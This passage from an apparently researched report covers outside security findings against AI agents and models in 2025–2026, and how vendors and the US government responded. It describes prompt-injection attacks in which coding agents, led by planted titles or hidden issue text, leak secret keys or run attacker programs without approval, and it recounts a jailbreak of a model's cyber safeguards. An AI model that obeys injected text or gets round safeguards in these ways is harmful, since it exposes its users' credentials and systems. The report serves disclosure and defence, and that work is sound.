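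| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Opus 5 with no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Opus 5 with all safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026 | Professional testers' attacks | Fable 5 with all safeguards | 0.3% |

Claude has clearly become harder to hijack, since attacks on the new test had a success rate of zero against Opus 5 and 16.7% against Opus 4.5. But the rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 1% in November 2025, with similar safeguards. Opus 5's zero means that this set of attacks failed, and a later set may do better, as happened with Opus 4.5.

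With the general release, Anthropic also loosened one of the original controls. Claude now acts without approval if a safety classifier judges the action safe and consistent with the user's request, though users can switch this off. The classifier should work well against a web page that tries to change the task, but it may work less well if a malicious extension has forged the request itself, as in Manifold's attack. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome, Comet and three other browser agents.

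### Outside findings or accepted risk

Brave has taken some credit for how other companies released their browsers. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib wrote that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. This is possible, because Brave published them two months before Atlas launched, and Atlas's logged-out mode resembles Brave's advice to isolate the agent. But Willison noted that ChatGPT's earlier agent, which OpenAI had documented in July 2025, before Brave's post, already offered something similar. OpenAI has not confirmed Sahib's claim.

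Anthropic's staged release seems to have followed from its own tests. It announced the pilot six days after Brave published the Comet attack, which left little time to plan it and run 123 test cases in response. Each time Anthropic let in more users, it cited its own lower attack rates. External testers also contributed attacks that Anthropic uses to train Claude, but that is a different kind of influence from a public demonstration.

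Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted the risk early. Anthropic published the 11.2% figure when it opened the pilot, and OpenAI's Stuckey called the problem unsolved a day after Atlas came out. Researchers who then showed that prompt injection worked were confirming what both companies had already conceded, which helps explain why one company acknowledged Zenity's reports and the other labeled them "informative". Perplexity had promised security in its marketing, and its replies ranged from denial to close cooperation.

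The demonstrations still led vendors to change more than their warnings. Perplexity blocked access to local files and Anthropic restricted commands from other extensions, each after an outsider found a specific attack route that the vendor could close without giving up the product. OpenAI had no such option with Zenity's attack on Atlas, because a browser agent is meant to read a web page and then act on another site. Manifold's finding is an exception, since Anthropic could have closed that route but apparently didn't.

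OpenAI eventually withdrew Atlas for commercial reasons, and the browser stopped working on August 9, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the decision to a plan to combine the company's products in a single desktop app. That app has its own browser, which can log in to the user's accounts and download files, so users who moved to it still face the risk that Stuckey described.

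## 2025–2026: Coding agents and rewards paid without public warnings

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, either on the developer's computer or in the cloud. Like a browser agent, it reads text from strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and open-source libraries. An attacker who hijacks the agent can also run commands, and developers' machines often store credentials for much larger systems.

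Rehberger spent much of 2025 testing these tools and published the results in August in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and several smaller companies. Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them privately first, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Some vendors fixed them within days, and a few stopped answering him. The table shows seven of the reports, ordered by how long he waited before publishing.

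| Vendor and product | Days from report to publication | Fixed by publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (code editor) | 35 | Yes |
| GitHub, Copilot | 44 | Yes |
| Google, Jules (remote takeover) | 74 | No known fix; Google said it was already tracking the problem |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 77 | Yes, 11 days after the report |
| Windsurf (code editor) | About 83 | No answer |
| Google, Jules (data leaks) | 84 | Not completely |
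| Cognition, Devin | 122 | No answer |

Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes a recurring sequence he calls the "AI Kill Chain". Injected text hijacks the agent, the agent misuses its legitimate authority, and a tool runs without anyone approving it. The fixes in the table mostly dealt with the last step.

Claude Code normally asked before running a command, but it exempted a short list of commands that looked harmless, and some of those could send data to an outside server. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* records that Rehberger suggested removing them from the list. GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings and turn off human approval. Microsoft patched this, but Rehberger's report was at most one reason for the fix. Microsoft told him that it was already tracking the problem, and Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* credits another researcher with reporting it too.

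Cursor could leak data by loading an image inside a diagram, a variant of the weakness Rehberger had found in ChatGPT in 2023. Cursor fixed the problem within a week, according to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*. The fix seems to have been incomplete, because INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) describes the same kind of leak in later versions.

### Publishing flaws that vendors had not fixed

Halfway through the series, Willison (2025) observed in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when a fix would have made the tool much less useful. This fits Devin, which Cognition designed to work with little supervision. Rehberger paid $500 for access and asked Devin to look into a GitHub issue. The issue led it to a web page he controlled, where it downloaded a program and, after the first attempt to run it failed, changed the file's permissions and ran it. Rehberger then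 had remote control of Devin's machine and could read any secrets stored there. Cognition acknowledged his report in April but did not answer his later questions, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*.

Willison's explanation fits Google's agent Jules less well. One of its data leaks again used images, a flaw that Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes as quite easy to fix. According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google closed the report on remote takeover after 12 days and did not answer questions about when it would act. Google then moved Jules from beta to general release, although as far as Rehberger could tell, the data leaks were only partly fixed.

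Rehberger published the unfixed flaws so that users could protect themselves and decide how much risk to accept. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) adds that he wanted to hold unresponsive vendors accountable. In April, he had urged Cognition to advise customers to take precautions such as keeping Devin off company networks, and his post on Devin gave them that advice. The post also showed attackers how to exploit the flaws, but Rehberger had found that such attacks often worked on the first try, so a capable attacker would have needed little help.

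Publicity did not make Windsurf noticeably more responsive. Rehberger had sent the company his reports on May 30. It acknowledged them a few days later but then ignored his questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. The security firm HiddenLayer (2025) reported a similar way to steal secrets on August 1, had received no reply by mid-September and published in October. Google later based its code editor, Antigravity, on Windsurf. Rehberger found that Antigravity had flaws he had already reported in Windsurf, according to daily.dev's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*.

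### Guan's attack on three GitHub agents

Anthropic issued a CVE and a public advisory for Rehberger's Claude Code finding. In October 2025, it received a more serious report about a related product but issued neither.

The report came from Aonan Guan, a security engineer studying Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that has Claude check GitHub pull requests for security problems. Developers use pull requests to propose changes and issues to report problems, and on a public project a stranger can usually open either. The tool used GitHub Actions, a service that can run programs automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue.

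According to Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the tool was vulnerable because it copied the pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt, put no limits on the commands Claude could run, and gave those commands access to the project's secret keys. In a test project, Guan wrote a title that made Claude run a harmless command and report the output as a "security finding". Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could by getting Claude to post the keys in a comment on the pull request, where an attacker could read them. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) points out that the attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the request and delete the comment.

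In November Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used to collect the keys and updated the documentation to warn that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks". His report almost certainly led to these changes, since they match it closely. Guan objected that another ordinary command could also collect the keys and that a code reviewer should have only the tools it needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

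Guan then worked with Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong to try the same approach on two other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps projects handle issues, published its own key in a public comment after the team posted text disguised as trusted instructions. Google paid $1,337 and added instructions to Gemini's system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged.

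GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected, with a filter to keep secrets away from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch secrets before the agent published any code, and a firewall. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only an innocent request. The agent collected four credentials that the filter had missed, encoded them so that the scanner did not recognize them, and published them in a pull request. The firewall let them through because Copilot has to send code to GitHub.

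GitHub had offered researchers a 10% bonus for flaws in this agent in October 2025 (GitHub, *Kicking off Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2025*, 2025). But it closed Guan's report, saying the issue was known, posed no significant risk, and was one it had been "unable to reproduce". Guan replied with extracts from Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It still called the problem a known "architectural limitation", but said it was exploring ways to restrict access further.

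When Guan published his findings on April 15, 2026, none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a public advisory, and none responded to Lyons's questions. The same year, Microsoft found that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

### How a missing advisory leaves old versions in use

A project that uses Anthropic's or Google's tool names it in a configuration file. The file can specify the latest version or pin the project to one version, a common precaution against tampered updates. When the vendor releases a fix, a pinned project keeps running the old code until someone edits the file. Guan told Lyons he knew "for sure" that some users were pinned to old versions.

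Companies rely on scanners that compare their software with databases of CVEs and advisories, and few read the release notes for every tool they use. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that if a flaw has no entry, the scanner does not flag it and the security team has nothing to track. Nobody then has a reason to edit the file, search old logs for signs of theft, or replace the keys. A stolen key keeps working until its owner cancels it or it expires.

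Attackers may be better informed than users during this time. The code Anthropic changed to block the command is public, so an attacker who follows the project could work out what the change was for and look for projects that lack it.

A public security record reaches people who never see the news. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes the flaw Rehberger found and notes that Anthropic had forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update. In June 2026, a CVE for another data leak in Claude Code led to an entry in the software company Red Hat's bug tracker, *Bug 2491853 (CVE-2026-54316)* (2026), which its product security team could then follow up.

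Nobody has published a count of the projects that Guan's attack could have reached, and it may be small. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub, by default, withholds secrets from pull requests from an outsider's copy of a project. An outsider could therefore steal keys through Anthropic's tool only where a project had relaxed this protection. The lack of an advisory also matters less for Copilot Agent, because it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure and users have no old version to replace. With a warning, though, they could have checked past issues for hidden text.

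### Was the tool only for trusted input?

None of the vendors has publicly explained why it issued no advisory, but Anthropic's documentation suggests a possible justification. Anthropic tells projects to use the tool only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve any workflow started by an outside contributor. No vendor can make a product safe in every configuration, and a vendor could argue that a project that ignores the instructions has created the risk itself.

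CVEs also suit model-level flaws poorly, because a CVE usually identifies certain versions as vulnerable and a later one as safe. Prompt injection affects every language model, so an accurate entry might have to cover every version of every agent that reads outside text. Scanners would flag all of them indefinitely, and users would learn to ignore the warning.

Vendors have used the first argument before. In July 2025 Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reported that a file's name could carry an attack. The vendor declined to fix this because it expected users to rely on Workspace Trust, a feature that restricts what the editor does in folders they don't trust. Google defended Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, by saying that users who worked without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning, although SC Media noted that the sandbox was off by default. Anthropic closed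 Rehberger's 2024 report on computer use because its disclaimer already covered the risk, according to his slides in Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025).

These arguments explain why a vendor might not promise a complete fix, but they are weaker reasons for not warning users. An advisory could have repeated the advice in Anthropic's documentation and reached people who installed the tool before Anthropic updated it. A tool that looks for dangerous code is most useful on contributions from strangers, so Anthropic could expect some projects to run it on them.

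The model's behavior was only part of the problem. Anthropic had chosen to let a code reviewer run unrestricted commands and access secret keys, and it could have changed both with ordinary code. Anthropic had also issued an earlier CVE for an attack on Claude Code that also required untrusted text, so that requirement had not prevented a CVE before.

Anthropic was just as quiet about an ordinary software bug. On April 3, 2026, Guan reported a way around the sandbox that restricts Claude Code. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had already found the flaw and released a fix on March 31. It closed his report as a duplicate and, according to *Even Claude agrees*, pointed out that "anyone can view" the change in its public code. Guan accepted the timeline but said it was "not the core issue." Anthropic had not assigned a CVE or mentioned the flaw in its release notes, so ThaiCERT's *Anthropic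 Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* relied on news reports when it advised users to update.

Anthropic is more open about flaws it finds in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the company aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or sooner if a patch appears. According to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, leading to 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories. A separate policy generally covers reports that outsiders send to Anthropic.

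### Friendly Fire

Anthropic and OpenAI both promote their coding agents for finding security flaws in open-source software. Because that use involves checking unfamiliar code, the companies can't easily limit the agents to trusted input. In 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, tested that use in a study called Friendly Fire.

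Milanov and Khlaaf ran Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in a mode where a safety classifier decides which commands can run without a person's approval. Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program, along with files that made it look like one of the project's own security checks. The attacker controlled only this library. When told to test the library's security, both agents ran the program without asking the user, which would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

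The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both ran the program anyway. The AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded on many repeated runs but gives no success rate, so the study cannot show how often these agents would fail.

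According to AI Now, the attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's security disclosure policies. Milanov and Khlaaf contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but they mention no reply from either in their account. They published the demonstration with a harmless program in place of the malicious one because they wanted users to protect themselves quickly and did not believe either company could fix the underlying flaw in its models.

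AI Now recommends against letting agents that can run arbitrary commands read untrusted data. This goes further than the experiment supports, because a developer could instead run the agent on an isolated machine that holds no keys or private files. Milanov and Khlaaf respond that sandboxes have flaws too, citing two CVEs in Claude Code's sandbox, but their attack did not try to escape from one. They also doubt that human approval would help much, since people who have to approve every command soon stop reading carefully.

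## June 2026: The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, AI vendors decided for themselves how to respond to flaws that outsiders found. That month, after Amazon researchers bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use it. The restriction came three days after the launch and led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone for nearly three weeks.

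The Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, which gave them control over only their own requests to the model. Any harm would have come from attackers using Fable 5 to break into third parties' software, but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

### The launch on June 9

In April, Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies through a program called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the general public. Fable 5 offered similar abilities to everyone, but with safety classifiers. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the classifiers passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which was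 the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

Anthropic reported at the launch that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, private organizations and its own staff.

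Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. Someone who got past a classifier might therefore get only harmless help. Anthropic made this point its main defense a few days later.

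A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given officials the launch date of Fable 5 several times and that officials had not objected. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to share new models with the government 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but sources told FOX Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test.

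### Pliny's public claim

Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had not got past its safety systems. Persuading the model to drop its own refusals does not turn off the classifiers, which run separately. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content from it.

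Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek cited no independent test of Pliny's claim. Anthropic's reply is still plausible, because Fable 5 is designed to route sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, which makes a screenshot of an answer weak evidence of which model produced it. Anthropic kept Fable 5 available and announced no change.

Public criticism did change a different Fable 5 safeguard that week. Anthropic had limited the model's help with developing advanced AI and had planned not to tell users when a weaker model was answering. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash from the AI community, and Fortune (2026) reported the change on June 11. The critics had an easier case to make than Pliny because Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard itself, so they had no technical claim to prove, and telling users about it required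 only a small change from the company.

### From Amazon's report to the Commerce Department's order

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they got past the cyber safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

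On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

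Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five unnamed companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

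The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because export rules can treat giving them a controlled technology as an export. The Commerce Department had not formally barred Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

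*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." He argued that it relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones that customers use over a network without receiving a copy.

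### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes it. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then acted "reluctantly" against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

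Unnamed officials were harsher. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

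A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to FOX Business. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, likewise complains that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

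The two sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that it did not do so until the letter arrived. They disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to fix the problem. A fix was hardly possible that afternoon, since the one officials eventually accepted was not announced until June 30. A demand to fix the problem within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw the model, which Anthropic declined to do.

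### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. On June 12, it said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could reproduce the one working exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's researchers had gone no further than the safety margin. If such a finding justified a recall, it wrote, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

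Sacks argued that a jailbreak could not be minor when the model was a cyberweapon. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's account contradicts this claim, and officials have not published evidence for it.

Anthropic's own warnings gave officials a good argument. The Center for AI Safety points out that the company had decided the model was too dangerous to release without its safeguards. If outsiders could easily bypass those safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too, and governments intervene over foreseeable risks of that size in other technologies.

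The dispute was therefore about whether to judge a bypass by what the testers obtained or by what a determined attacker might obtain with more effort. Anthropic's comparison addresses the first well but can't fully settle the second, because a test on flaws that weak models can also find reveals little about what Fable 5 would have done on a harder target. Still, the known results fit Anthropic's description of a narrow jailbreak much better than they fit the claim of unlimited access.

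Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, offered the only detailed outside assessment. Anthropic had privately sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the website of her company, Luta Security, she called the order "heavy-handed and hasty". She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help, the kind programmers need to fix flaws before attackers find them, and she did not consider this a bypass. She argued that any attempt to remove this capability would make the model worse for defenders, while attackers could turn to foreign models not covered by US export controls.

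Moussouris had already seen export controls have unintended effects. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered the routine work of reporting and fixing vulnerabilities. She served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader, which is a reason for some caution about her view. But she sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticizing. Anthropic's later tests also supported her view that other models could do nearly everything in the report.

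On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had nearly 150 signatures two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), as Nusca (2026) reported in *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*.

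The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". It argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders when Chinese models were only months behind. Some signers opposed AI regulation altogether. If the government regulated models, the signers wanted it to rely on scientific evaluations, make its rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety required.

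Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's report, so most of the signers could not judge its finding. Their letter is good evidence of how security teams use these models and what they lose without them, but weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

### Amazon's independence

Amazon was a less independent critic than Rehberger or Guan. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. It was also one of the first Glasswing partners and sold access to Fable 5 from launch day, when its cloud division, AWS (2026), advertised the model's "strong safeguards".

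These ties make the warning more believable in one respect, because Amazon stood to lose money if Fable 5 left the market and had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But Amazon had other interests. It sells cloud services to governments, so it benefits from officials' trust, and it could face blame if attackers misused a model it distributes. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

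It is also unclear who started the tests. Nolan cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If that is right, Amazon was working partly as an informal government tester and was less like an ordinary outside researcher.

Amazon had advantages that few outsiders have. Its researchers could compare Fable 5 with Mythos, which most people could not use, and its chief executive could speak to the treasury secretary on the day he asked to. Jassy may not have wanted an order against one company's models, since he was reportedly concerned about every company's. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

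### The terms of the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday, Politico had reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

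The government let a group of US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The department itself had treated the old safeguards as inadequate on June 12.

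On the scale of vendor responses, Anthropic went from withdrawing a product to blocking one attack path. Amazon's report clearly led to the new classifier, since Anthropic says so and trained the classifier on the behavior the report described. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defense. Given the 99% figure, she seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the extra false alarms support her concern about defensive use. She titled her July 2 post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders."

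Anthropic also made commitments in return. Lutnick's terms, as Stanciuc (2026) lists them in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, were that the company would actively search for security problems and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own version is more specific:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to the safeguards, before a broad release.
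- Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so parts of this extended existing work. The company also began drafting a jailbreak severity framework with Amazon and other companies and opened a program for jailbreak reports on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. None of the published terms requires a model that nobody can jailbreak, so officials seem to have dropped that demand.

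### Why Amazon's finding removed the model and Pliny's did not

At least three outside findings about Fable 5's safeguards reached Anthropic before the order. Only Amazon's led to any known government action.

| Finding | How it became known | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| The UK AI Security Institute's partial progress toward a universal jailbreak | Anthropic disclosed it at the launch | Released the model |
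| Pliny's claim | Pliny posted screenshots | Disputed the claim and left the model up |
| Amazon's bypass | Amazon told Anthropic, then officials | Called it narrow, left the model up until the order, and later trained a classifier |

Anthropic built a new classifier after Amazon's report but not after Pliny's posts. The quality of the evidence is a good reason for this difference and explains part of it. Anthropic could check Amazon's report and confirmed that the technique worked, but it never accepted that Pliny had got past the classifiers.

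The severity of the findings is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor and kept Fable 5 running after receiving the report. The UK institute's work was potentially more serious because it pointed toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic mentioned that work in its launch post, yet the model went on sale without any known objection from US officials.

The source of the warning mattered more. Jassy ran one of Anthropic's largest investors and was already speaking with the White House by phone, while Pliny was a pseudonymous X user. Sacks stressed the source's credibility when he defended the order, and calls from at least five other companies would have made the warning harder to dismiss.

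Officials may also have discounted the best outside assessment they had because of who wrote it. Axios reported that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have inflamed the dispute by consulting her, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Chris Krebs's endorsement of her analysis reportedly did not help. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the federal cybersecurity agency after Krebs contradicted his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The claim about the administration's view comes from one unnamed source, and none of this bears on whether Moussouris read the report correctly.

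The threat of penalties was the immediate cause of the withdrawal; Amazon's standing had not been enough. By Friday afternoon, Anthropic had the report, hours of calls from officials and a 90-minute deadline. Bessent had also told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico. Fable 5 stayed up throughout, then went offline within about five hours of Lutnick's letter.

Officials' existing distrust of Anthropic may help explain why the government used its power in response to this finding. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration had responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was contesting in court. Two days after the order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved his department right to have expelled Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).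 Sacks denied that the dispute and the export controls were connected.

Officials were separately worried about foreign access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111, among them a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

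The scope of the order suggests that foreign access did matter. A jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, but the Commerce Department restricted access only for foreign nationals. The order also covered Mythos 5, which went to a small group of trusted organizations and had no cyber safeguards for Amazon's technique to bypass. The focus on foreigners may partly reflect the legal tool, since export controls are designed to restrict foreign access. But if officials had been concerned only about the jailbreak, they would have had little reason to include Mythos 5.

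Amazon's report still best explains the timing. Officials had let the launch go ahead, acted the day after Jassy's call, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Distrust of Anthropic and fear of Chinese access probably explain why they responded to a modest finding with such a drastic measure. Without the order, Anthropic would most likely have kept Fable 5 available while it worked on a fix. According to the June 14 open letter, Anthropic was already addressing Amazon's research.

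Other developers now also had to consider how the government would react. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which someone familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime." Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a release when outside assessments found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic objected that officials had used that power without a transparent process or written evidence. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

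## Bug bounties for flaws in models, 2023–2026

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, it invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne. Few bug bounties accepted jailbreaks. OpenAI had set the pattern in April 2023, when it began paying outsiders for security flaws in its products but refused to pay for flaws in its models. Over the next three years, vendors started to pay for some flaws in models, usually on narrow terms and often in private.

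### OpenAI's first rules

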